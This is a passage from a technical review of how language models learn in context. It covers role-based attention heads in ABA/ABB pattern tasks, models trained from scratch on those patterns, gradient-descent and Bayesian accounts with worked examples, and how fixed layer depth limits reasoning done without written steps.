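In the role test, "ixe" is the right answer to neither prompt. A head that merely carried the answer from one prompt to the other would change nothing, but if the patch carries the role B, the model should apply that role to the original last line and answer "ixe".

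The score for a patch is the change in the gap between the two logits:

$$s = (\ell^{*}_{\text{ixe}} - \ell^{*}_{\text{ks}}) - (\ell_{\text{ixe}} - \ell_{\text{ks}})$$

Here $\ell$ is a logit before the patch and $\ell^{*}$ is the same logit after it. If the logit for "ixe" is 5 below the logit for "ks" before the patch and 4 below it afterwards, the score is 1.

In the role test, patches had an effect in early layers at the third item of each example and in intermediate layers at the final position. In the token test, patches had an effect in later layers at the final position. The three-stage account predicts this order. Only a small fraction of individual heads had significant scores.

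The attention patterns also fit this account. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in ABA prompts and to the second in ABB prompts. From the final position, symbolic induction heads attended to the third item of each example, and retrieval heads attended to whichever item in the last line was the answer.

Yang and colleagues then compared the heads' outputs across prompts. If a head represents roles, its outputs should be similar whenever the role is the same, whatever the tokens. If it represents tokens, they should be similar whenever the token is the same. These are the correlations between each prediction and the similarities they measured:

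| Heads | Role prediction | Token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The first two groups of heads mostly represent roles but retain some information about the tokens. A linear probe still identified the role from their outputs with 98% accuracy on tokens absent from its training data. The keys of the symbol abstraction heads fit the account less well. These heads should find matches by comparing tokens, but their keys resembled the role prediction (0.62) more than the token prediction (0.22).

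### What the ablations establish

Yang and colleagues ablated the heads of each type one after another, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect.

This is good evidence that the model needs each group for this task. The experiment did not measure what else the model lost, so the heads may also do other jobs. Yang and colleagues also call the heads sufficient because patching them shifts the logits as predicted, which is a weaker standard than the usual sufficiency test for a circuit.

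The ablations also don't show whether these are new kinds of head. Symbolic induction scores had almost no correlation with prefix matching scores (0.11), so symbolic induction heads are not ordinary induction heads. Their scores correlated strongly with FV scores (0.86), so they seem to be largely the FV heads for this task.

The three-stage account also explains where a function vector comes from. When Yang and colleagues computed FV scores at the third item of each example instead of at the end of the prompt, the scores correlated with those of the symbol abstraction heads (0.47). So early heads may work out the task separately for each example, and later heads may combine the results.

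### More examples strengthen the same heads

The 70-billion-parameter model is nearly perfect after two examples, which makes it hard to see what the examples contribute. Smaller models improve more gradually. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gets 17% of ABA patterns right after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Melissa Wessel used Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 billion) to test whether additional examples bring in new heads or strengthen the same ones.

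Additional examples mostly strengthen the same symbolic induction heads. In Gemma, the same four ranked in the top five at every number of examples tested. The strongest head's score on ABB prompts rose from 0.9 after one example to 7.4 after ten. The ranking changed more in Qwen, where only one symbolic induction head was always in the top five. Wessel computed the scores only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the one-example results for Gemma exclude its failures, which were far more common than its successes.

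Wessel then took head outputs from a prompt with ten examples and patched them into prompts with one example or none. The table gives accuracy on ABA patterns:

| Model | Examples in prompt | No patch | Symbolic induction heads | Same heads, source with other tokens | Retrieval heads | All stages | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 1% | 31% | 23% | 18% | 56% | 1% |
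| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 17% | 71% | 54% | 67% | 88% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 3% | 36% | 39% | 48% | 72% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 60% | 83% | 83% | 85% | 95% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0 | 0% | 7% | 1% | 16% | 44% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1 | 27% | 83% | 56% | 86% | 96% | 30% |

A prompt without examples has no third item at which to patch symbol abstraction heads, so the rise from 1% to 56% in Gemma came from patching only seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads, out of 208 heads. The model completed the same unfinished line with A when the patch came from an ABA prompt and with B when it came from an ABB prompt.

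However, the figures for patching all stages overstate how much of the effect comes from the rule, because the two prompts shared their last line and the retrieval heads' outputs already contained the answer. Wessel argues that if these heads simply delivered the answer, patching them alone would have worked better. But patching them alone reached 48% in Llama with no examples, which suggests that they delivered it fairly often.

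The column for a source with different tokens is the better test because those patches can't contain the answer. In Llama, they worked as well as patches from a source with the same tokens. In Gemma, they kept about 70% of the improvement. In Qwen without examples, they did almost nothing for ABA but raised accuracy on ABB from 3% to 27%. So symbolic induction heads can carry a rule to new tokens, but how much the signal depends on the tokens varies by model.

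Even heads that pass other tests may not show such transfer. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examines heads that matter for arithmetic, comparisons and dates in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One head in Qwen2.5 was important for adding and subtracting times, and restoring its activation repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Yet patching its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt did not transfer addition. The patch made the sum more likely, but a control patch from a prompt with the same operation did so slightly more. By this standard, Wessel's patches between different tokens are stronger evidence for a role-based signal than the ablations and probes of Yang and colleagues.

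Wessel concludes that the circuit is present before any examples. In one sense this must be true, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. The more informative finding is that the later stages respond to a suitable signal even when the prompt hasn't produced one. A function vector can also supply that signal. With the symbolic induction heads ablated and no examples in the prompt, Gemma still got 89% of ABB patterns and 65% of ABA patterns right when given a function vector, but Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25. At its natural strength, with all heads intact, the vector raised accuracy on ABA to only 2%.

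### A different solution in models trained from scratch

Researchers can't determine what causes these heads to form by studying pretrained models alone, because they can't vary the training data. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) had already found that even a two-layer model can learn abstract templates. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns and varied both the data and the architecture. Their standard model had 12 layers and 12 heads, like the smallest GPT-2. Each prompt contained one example and two further tokens, all drawn at random from a fixed vocabulary.

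The trained model had three symbol abstraction heads in an early layer, with the same attention pattern as in Llama, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, it copied both tokens of the unfinished line to the final position and stored them in a separate subspace for each role. Later layers rotated these subspaces, depending on the rule, so that the right token ended up where the output layer reads.

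A toy version with two numbers shows how a model can use a rotation to choose between tokens. In this version, the final position holds the vector $(a, b)$, where $a$ stands for the A token and $b$ for the B token, and the output layer reads only the second number. For ABB, the model leaves the vector alone and outputs $b$. For ABA, it rotates the vector by 90 degrees to $(-b, a)$ and outputs $a$.

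Li and Webb tested this by training a probe on ABA prompts, where the A token is always the answer, and testing it on ABB prompts, where it never is, and vice versa. In layers 0 to 4, the probe always classified tokens by their role. From layer 7 on, it always classified them by whether they were the answer. The switch is consistent with a rotation in the middle layers, but this evidence is correlational, whereas patching gives causal evidence for the symbol abstraction heads.

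The stages may be missing because of the task, since symbolic induction heads combine information from several examples and these prompts had only one. Li and Webb suspect that the other two groups would appear only with more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies.

### Varied data and abstract rules

To measure whether a model had an abstract representation of the rule, Li and Webb tried to swap the role at the third token of the example. They averaged the residual stream there over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. In a new ABA prompt, they then made this change in every layer $\ell$:

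$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \bar z_\ell^{\,\text{ABA}} + \bar z_\ell^{\,\text{ABB}}$$

The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the answer that the opposite rule requires. A high flip rate means that one direction in the residual stream encodes the rule for all tokens. These are the results:

| What Li and Webb varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
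| Distinct training prompts | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50: 0%; 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role in training | All: about 0% | None: 98% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

Models trained on only 200 prompts also failed on new prompts, so the first row mostly shows that a model can't have an abstract rule if it hasn't learned the task. In the third row, every token appeared only as A or only as B during training, and models still got nearly everything right on similar prompts. But models with a vocabulary of 100 failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles, which suggests that they had learned which tokens go with which role. Models with a larger vocabulary passed the reversed test regardless of how many tokens had a fixed role.

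In the comparison between two and ten rules, the two rules were three tokens long and the ten rules were five tokens long, so the longer patterns may account for some of the difference.

Diversity also affects when the abstract rule appears. Li and Webb measured these flip rates when a model first reached 95% accuracy. With vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply when training continued long past that point. Li and Webb attribute the early success to simple statistics of the tokens. It is unclear what those statistics would be, since each token was equally likely to be A or B in this experiment. The model may have learned a separate comparison for each token, which would be feasible for 50 tokens but not for 10,000.

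A much smaller model, with two layers of two heads each, skipped the early phase. With 50 tokens, its flip rate was already 96% when it reached the accuracy threshold, compared with 0% for the standard model. Limited capacity can therefore have the same effect as diverse data, presumably because both rule out the less abstract solution. This complicates the paper's conclusion that data diversity matters and architecture does not. The general pattern still agrees with the copying experiments of Song and colleagues, whose model memorised segments when it saw too few of them.

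### Networks without attention

Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that might help with abstract roles. They gave each position its own feedforward weights, used one matrix for queries, keys and values, and replaced the dot product in attention with a small network. The flip rate stayed at 100% for the first two changes and was about 90% for the third. They then trained a network without attention, which received all the token embeddings joined into one vector. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, but it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

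The results were much the same on a second task, in which a model is given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to output "tall". When arbitrary tokens replaced the words, both transformers and networks without attention represented which pair a name belonged to, regardless of the name.

So attention is not necessary for learning an abstract rule of this kind. This is consistent with the ablations in Llama, which concern how one trained model performs the task. A transformer can move information between positions only through attention, so any solution it learns has to involve some attention heads. Symbol abstraction heads are thus part of how transformers implement the rule, but the rule seems to be abstract largely because of the training data.

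The evidence from the network without attention is also weaker than its flip rate suggests. In the transformer, Li and Webb changed the activations only at the third token. The other network's hidden state is not divided by position, so they changed all of it in every layer. This shows that some direction encodes the rule independently of the tokens, but not that the network assigns a role to the third token and then uses it. How the network applies the rule is unknown. It also has a fixed input window of 16 positions with separate weights for each, so the result is little evidence about prompts in which the number and location of the examples vary, where attention has an obvious advantage.

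### Whether the roles are symbols

Yang and colleagues call the mechanism symbolic because it represents a variable the same way whatever the variable's value, and because the variable works as a pointer to a value stored elsewhere. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky et al. (2025) showed that transformers can process symbols in principle by compiling symbolic programs into one. Their work concerns what such networks can compute rather than what they learn.

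The evidence for the first property is mixed. Probes can read roles independently of the tokens, but the heads' outputs also retain some information about token identity, and Wessel's patches lost part of their effect in two of three models when the tokens changed. Opiełka and colleagues found that the vectors FV heads write for one relation differ greatly between open and multiple-choice questions. If symbolic induction heads are FV heads, this also counts against the first property, because a symbol for "opposite" should not depend on the question's format.

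Retrieval heads in Llama provide reasonable evidence for the second property, since they attend to a different item depending on the predicted role. Li and Webb's models represent an abstract rule without using a pointer to apply it. Their rotation doesn't need to select an item to attend to, because both tokens are already at the final position.

In ABA and ABB patterns, A is always the first item and B the second, so "repeat A" and "repeat the first item" give the same answer, and the task can't distinguish an abstract variable from a position in a list. Yang and colleagues used four-token patterns to examine how symbolic induction heads find the right item in earlier examples. The heads' keys and queries matched an item's position in its example better than the role of the item before it.

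Tests on richer tasks give more support for a general three-stage layout than for a general mechanism. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages when models completed analogies between letter strings, such as "i j k" to "i j l", and between words. For letter strings, feedforward layers seemed to change the letter after retrieval heads had fetched it. For word pairs, the symbolic induction scores for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so the heads that mattered for one relation tended not to matter for the other. All the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families had the three stages on ABA and ABB patterns. GPT-2 models did poorly on these patterns and had few or no symbol abstraction heads.

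"Role-based" is a safer description of these results than "symbolic", because Yang and colleagues leave open whether models implement symbolic processes exactly or only approximate them. They still take their findings to support the old view that human-like reasoning needs some kind of symbol processing, innate or learned. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) draw a different lesson in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, although Taylor Webb is an author of both papers. They argue that the way people combine ideas and learn quickly, once among the best evidence that human thought is symbolic, is weaker evidence now that neural networks can do similar things.

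## In-context learning as training or inference inside the forward pass

The explanations so far start from individual components, such as heads that copy a token or carry information about the task. Other researchers start from the whole computation and propose that a transformer reading examples runs a learning algorithm on them in its activations, while its weights stay fixed. Candidates include gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, and Bayesian inference, which treats the examples as evidence about the task.

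### One gradient step as attention

Gradient descent lowers a loss by moving the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces it fastest. Suppose a linear model predicts $Wx$ for an input $x$, and there are $N$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$. The loss is the average squared error, halved for convenience:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

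$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i - W x_i)\,x_i^\top$$

If $W$ starts at zero, the error $y_i - W x_i$ on each example is simply $y_i$, and the weights after the step are $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. Applying them to a new input gives

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}})$$

A linear attention head, which has no softmax, computes this kind of sum. The example inputs are the keys, the new input is the query, and the example outputs, scaled by $\eta/N$, are the values. The head weights each example output in proportion to the dot product of its input with the query.

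For the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the query 3 and a learning rate of 0.4, the dot products are 3 and 6, so the prediction is $(0.4/2) \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$. One step of explicit training gives the same answer, because it moves the weight from 0 to $(0.4/2) \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$, and $2 \times 3 = 6$. A softmax head with these scores and unscaled values would return about 3.9, because a weighted average of 2 and 4 can't exceed 4.

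The result is exactly right only because the learning rate suits these inputs. A rate of 0.2 gives a prediction of 3. A rate of 0.4 gives 24 if the examples are 2 → 4 and 4 → 8, which follow the same rule. A model that relied on one such step would need a learning rate tuned to the inputs it usually receives.

### Constructed weights and trained weights

Showing that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent does not establish that small transformers learn such weights when trained on regression. Neither finding implies that pretrained language models work this way.

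Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that suitable weights exist by constructing them for a single linear attention head whose tokens each hold an input and its output. The QK circuit compares inputs, and the OV circuit computes each example's error, so the construction also works from nonzero starting weights $W_0$. Stacking layers gives several steps of gradient descent. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, gave a more complex construction that uses standard transformer layers. It can also perform ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights.

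To see what models learn through training, both groups gave them prompts in which each set of examples came from a new random linear function, so memorising answers could not help. They followed *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), which used 20-dimensional inputs and compared models with least squares, the best possible method for that problem.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention on ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. Its loss equalled that of one gradient step with the best learning rate, and both got worse in the same way on inputs outside the training range. After the researchers corrected for one scale factor, the QK and OV products matched the construction. Averaging the trained and constructed products left the loss unchanged. This is strong evidence because it compares the weights as well as the predictions. *Context Collapse* (2026)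 also summarises a supporting proof by Ahn and colleagues that the optimal solution in a simplified setting is one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the gradient differently in different directions.

The match with gradient descent is looser in more realistic models. Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps. Softmax attention and normalisation layers weakened the match further. When inputs and outputs came in separate tokens, as they do in text, a two-layer model matched one gradient step, not two. Shortly before its loss fell to the level of one step, its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token. The researchers infer that the first layer copies each output to its input's position, similar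 to what a previous-token head does, and that the second layer performs the gradient step.

Akyürek and colleagues found that the algorithm that best matches a model's predictions depends on the model's depth. On eight-dimensional problems, one-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was not close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. The deep models could still be using gradient descent, since many gradient steps from zero also converge to the least-squares solution, and predictions alone can't distinguish this repeated procedure from a direct one.

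Akyürek and colleagues used probes to decode the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ from activations around layer 7 and the fitted weights from activations around layer 12. This order is consistent with both gradient descent and ridge regression. The constructions store these quantities linearly, but nonlinear probes decoded them better than linear ones, so the trained models may run a related algorithm in a different form. Probes also can't show that the models use these quantities.

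### Comparisons in pretrained language models

Language models are trained on text rather than regression prompts, but Dai and colleagues argued in 2023 that in-context learning in GPT-like models still resembles fine-tuning on the examples. They found that placing the examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on them changed attention outputs in similar ways.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with models of 1.3 billion parameters. They showed that the original measure could give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25, because it normalised the vectors before subtracting them. With a corrected measure, untrained models scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five datasets, although untrained models can't learn in context. But on a second measure, based on changes in attention scores,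 the trained model scored clearly higher than the untrained ones on three of the five.

Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, layer 5's computation can depend only on earlier layers. In fine-tuning, the update to layer 5 depends on gradients passed back through all the later layers. They tried a version of gradient descent that updates each layer using only a prediction made from that layer's output. This raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

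Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They either put one to eight examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples, updating all the weights or just one layer's value matrix. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the model's ten most probable tokens less than replacing prompting with fine-tuning did. The model classified only 42% of news stories correctly after fine-tuning on eight examples, and 69% after fine-tuning on 512.

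Another argument is that the order of the examples often affects a language model's answer. Order can't affect the result of standard gradient descent, which averages over all the examples. Akyürek and colleagues' construction processes examples one at a time, so order can have some effect. But Shen and colleagues found that prompting was more sensitive to order than fine-tuning, even when they fine-tuned with SGD and Adam, two other common optimisers.

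Shen and colleagues also consider the constructed weights implausible. With LLaMA's 4,096-dimensional vectors for both inputs and outputs, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's query and key matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of those in the value matrix. LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. However, this comparison tests only the literal form of the construction. As von Oswald and colleagues pointed out, only the products of the matrices have to match, so the separate matrices can be dense. The products can also be dense if the model stores inputs along arbitrary directions in the residual stream.

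The factor $\eta/N$ is a more serious problem, because fixed weights can't change with the number of examples. Softmax might partly solve this, since it divides a fixed amount of attention among the positions.

Together, the comparisons are good evidence that a prompt does not have the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model. They provide less evidence about whether the activations contain a small linear model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every possible sub-model, and that their target, an equivalence for any pretrained model and any task, may be too strong. But neither study found such a linear model in a pretrained language model.

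### A prompt rewritten as a weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a different kind of equivalence, which does hold in standard transformers. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output at the query token without the examples, and $a'$ its output with them. The next feedforward layer multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$. Removing the examples and adding the following matrix to $W$ leaves the result unchanged:

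$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ confirms this. Since $a^\top a = \lVert a \rVert^2$, the product is $W(a'-a)$, so $(W+\Delta W)a = Wa'$. The change has rank one, so it acts on only one direction of its input, and it is the smallest matrix that makes this equality hold. In blocks with a residual stream, the rewriting also requires a change to a bias vector, which Dherin and colleagues compare to a function vector. They confirmed the result numerically in a ten-layer transformer, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

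For a small example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $a = (1, 0)$ and $a' = (1, 2)$. Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 2)$ as required. For another query with $a = (0, 1)$, however, this matrix does nothing, even if the examples should change the answer. Each query needs its own weight change.

An exact rewriting like this does not identify a mechanism for in-context learning. Calculating $\Delta W$ requires $a'$, so attention must already have extracted whatever the model learns from the examples, and the formula doesn't show how. The equivalence also holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained model, and for other architectures such as recurrent networks, so it can't explain why some models learn from examples and others don't. Dherin and colleagues say that the hardware never computes the weight change.

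They also write the successive changes from lengthening the prompt as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this too is possible for any sequence of changes, because one can always choose a loss with the required gradient. The loss becomes the ordinary squared error only for special weights like those in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. One experiment is more informative because it found that the implicit changes pointed in nearly the same direction as real fine-tuning updates, although its model was trained on linear regression.

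In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tested how far a single fixed weight change, fitted to many inputs at once, can replace an instruction in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. On adding and multiplying numbers, the edited model without the instruction and the original model with it both got everything right. On French-to-English translation, accuracy was 93% with the edit and 97% with the instruction, but on naming capitals it was 48% with the edit and 79% with the instruction. A fixed weight change can therefore replace some prompts, but much of a prompt's effect can depend on the query.

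### The prompt as evidence about the task

The documents a language model trains on usually keep to one subject and style, so the model can predict the rest of a document better if it works out these hidden properties. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the same ability lets a model infer what the examples in a prompt have in common.

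Suppose the task is either to name a country's capital or to name its largest city. For two tasks A and B, and examples that are independent once the task is known, Bayes' rule says

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{examples})}{P(B \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(\text{example}_i \mid A)}{P(\text{example}_i \mid B)}$$

Suppose the model initially assigns a 20% probability to the task being to name a country's capital and 80% to it being to name the largest city. When the two cities differ, the correct answer for the task appears 90% of the time and the other city appears 10% of the time. The query is "Canada →".

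| Examples so far | Odds, capital to largest city | Probability of the capital task | Probability of "Ottawa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% | 26% |
| France → Paris | 1 to 4 | 20% | 26% |
| France → Paris, Australia → Canberra | 9 to 4 | 69% | 65% |
| France → Paris, Australia → Canberra, Turkey → Ankara | 81 to 4 | 95% | 86% |

Paris fits both tasks, so the first example doesn't change the odds. Each of the next two multiplies the odds by nine. To predict the answer, the model averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by each task's probability.

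If this account is right, examples that distinguish between likely tasks should help most, and a task that seemed unlikely at the start should need more examples. As informative examples steadily accumulate, accuracy should rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. The order of the examples should not matter if the model treats them as independent. A model that only chooses among tasks it already knows could recognize one of them from the examples, but could not learn a wholly new task.

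The last restriction weakens when the set of possible tasks is large. If the set includes every linear function, choosing among tasks amounts to regression. In a further experiment, Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the outputs. The best Bayesian predictor is then ridge regression with a penalty equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights. For each combination of variances they tried, the ridge predictor closest to the transformer was the one with this penalty. So the same small models can make nearly Bayesian predictions while using some regression algorithm to compute them.

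### Tests of the Bayesian account

The original evidence came from artificial text that Xie and colleagues generated from hidden concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, learned in context when trained on this text. Xie and colleagues' theory assumes that text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which each token depends on an unseen state that changes step by step. The theory does not prove that models perform Bayesian inference on arbitrary natural-language prompts, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out.

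Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a two-concept version of Bayes' rule to the behavior of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The prompts contained up to 128 yes-or-no answers that a certain kind of person, such as a narcissist, would give. As the number of answers grew, the model's probability of answering like that person rose along an S-shaped curve. Adding a vector for the personality to the model's activations shifted the curve, which Bigelow and colleagues treat as a change in the odds before any answers are seen. Their predictions for vector strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

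The fit is impressive, but it required changing the simple rule above. Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence from $N$ examples grow in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$ and estimated $\alpha$ from the data. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a hundred examples would count only ten times as much as one. An ideal reasoner would give every example full weight if the examples were independent. The result supports the idea that models accumulate evidence for a concept, but not that they weigh it optimally.

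Tests of example order have been less favourable to the Bayesian account. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found that language models violate exchangeability, the condition that reordering independent data should leave predictions unchanged. Other studies found that models weight evidence by its position and are Bayesian only on average over different orders. However, exact Bayesian inference can also depend on order. In a hidden Markov model, rearranging a sequence changes its probability, and Xie and colleagues' models were also sensitive to example order. These results are therefore stronger evidence against the simple Bayesian account, which treats examples as independent, than against Bayesian accounts in general.

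In the most recent test, models had to state their probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented classes of proteins and put the starting probabilities, the possible experiments and the distributions of their results in the prompt. After each result, the model had to update its probability for each of eight classes. Without written reasoning, five open models soon departed from the correct values. Their final probability for the true class was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, newer models came close to the exact answer, though Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run code to come close when the problem had no closed-form solution.

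Filbry and colleagues show that a forward pass is not a general-purpose Bayesian calculator, even when the prompt contains all the information needed. This does not settle whether few-shot learning is Bayesian. Xie and colleagues' theory concerns how examples affect the next token, and a model could use examples well to predict that token without being able to report probabilities over invented classes. The models' success with reasoning is not evidence for the theory either, since they wrote out Bayes' rule and worked through it.

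### Learning algorithms and circuits

The Bayesian account describes which predictions a model should make from given examples, and a circuit account describes how the model's components produce them, so both can in principle be true of the same model. For example, FV heads could carry a mixture of task vectors whose strengths reflect the evidence for each task.

An induction head's predictions can be close to those of Bayesian inference. Suppose 2 has followed 9 three times, 3 has followed it once, and no other successor is possible. A head that attends equally to all four successors gives 2 and 3 weights of 75% and 25%. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the possible frequencies would predict 67% and 33%, and the two answers converge as the sequence gets longer. The circuit and Bayesian accounts conflict only where a circuit's output differs from what the evidence supports, as when the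 order of the examples changes the prediction.

The claim that the model performs gradient descent is more specific, because it describes intermediate steps that a circuit would have to carry out. Yet a single step is hard to distinguish from copying. If tokens are represented by unit vectors that are perpendicular to one another, the dot product of two inputs is 1 when they are the same token and 0 otherwise. The formula for $\hat y$ then adds up the outputs that followed earlier copies of the current token, as an induction head does. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of their mechanism, but one could equally describe the single gradient step as soft copying.

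Gradient descent differs from copying when the model already has a prediction to correct, because it passes on the error $y_i - W_0 x_i$ instead of $y_i$. Ye and colleagues found an off-by-one addition circuit in Gemma 2 that does something similar. Its heads carry the difference between the expected and actual answers from the examples to the query. But Ye and colleagues attribute this to a form of induction, and many learning rules other than gradient descent also use errors. To support gradient descent specifically, a study would have to show that the circuit weights each error by the similarity between its example and the query.

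## Why a fixed number of layers limits reasoning without written steps

In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each layer performs one step of gradient descent, so a ten-layer model can take ten steps before it produces an answer. The number of layers similarly limits how many sequential steps any computation can take within a single forward pass.

The serial depth of a computation is the number of operations that have to happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. The obvious way to solve a problem can have more serial depth than the problem requires. For example, adding eight numbers from left to right takes seven additions in a row, but adding them in pairs takes only three rounds, with four, two and one additions done at the same time in each.

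A transformer has the same serial depth for every token, because a result from layer 5 can feed into layer 6 but never back into layer 5. A longer prompt adds positions that are processed in parallel, but no layers. Writing a token adds depth because the last layer's output determines the token, which then enters the first layer at the next position. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens before its answer can pass a result through its layers 101 times, for a total of 3,232 layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero.

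They use the same idea to explain why writing rows of dots did not help in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. The dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they carry no result back to the first layer. Even a meaningful token carries little information, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens.

### Following a chain of hops

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies serial depth with a task that applies the induction rule repeatedly. Each hop goes from a token to the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. In "baebcabebdea", the last earlier "a" is at position 6, so one hop from the final "a" leads to the "b" at position 7. The last "b" before position 7 is at position 4 and is followed by "c", so the second hop leads to "c".

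For a sequence $X$, the rule for one hop from position $i$ is

$$\operatorname{find}(i) = \max\{\, j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i \,\}$$

The $k$-hop task is to apply this rule $k$ times and output the token at the position reached. This appears to need $k$ operations in a row, but a transformer can double the distance with each layer. Two layers form an induction circuit that stores, at every position, where one hop leads. In the third layer, each position reads the pointer stored at its own destination, which gives two hops. The fourth layer does the same with the two-hop pointers, which gives four. These are the results for all positions in the example from which at least one hop is possible:

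| Position and token | One hop (layer 2) | Two hops (layer 3) | Four hops (layer 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, b | 2, a | – | – |
| 6, a | 3, e | – | – |
| 7, b | 5, c | – | – |
| 8, e | 4, b | 2, a | – |
| 9, b | 8, e | 4, b | – |
| 11, e | 9, b | 8, e | 2, a |
| 12, a | 7, b | 5, c | – |

Sanford and colleagues proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers with one head each are enough for $k$ hops, for any $k$. Eleven layers are therefore enough for 1,000 hops, and 21 are enough for a million. Their proof allows arbitrary functions at each position and restricts only how positions exchange information.

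Trained models learned similar solutions. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers of up to 5 million parameters on 100-token sequences with up to 16 hops. Four-layer models did well up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8 and six-layer models up to 16. The models' attention patterns closely matched intermediate pointers like those in the table.

A model that writes its steps doesn't need the doubling, but it has to write positions, not just letters. If it wrote only "b" after the first hop, the most recent earlier "b" would be the one at position 9, and the next hop would give "d" instead of "c". If it writes "7", a third layer can look up the one-hop pointer that two layers have already stored at position 7, and the model can then write "5". Three layers are therefore enough for any number of hops, but the model has to write about one token per hop.

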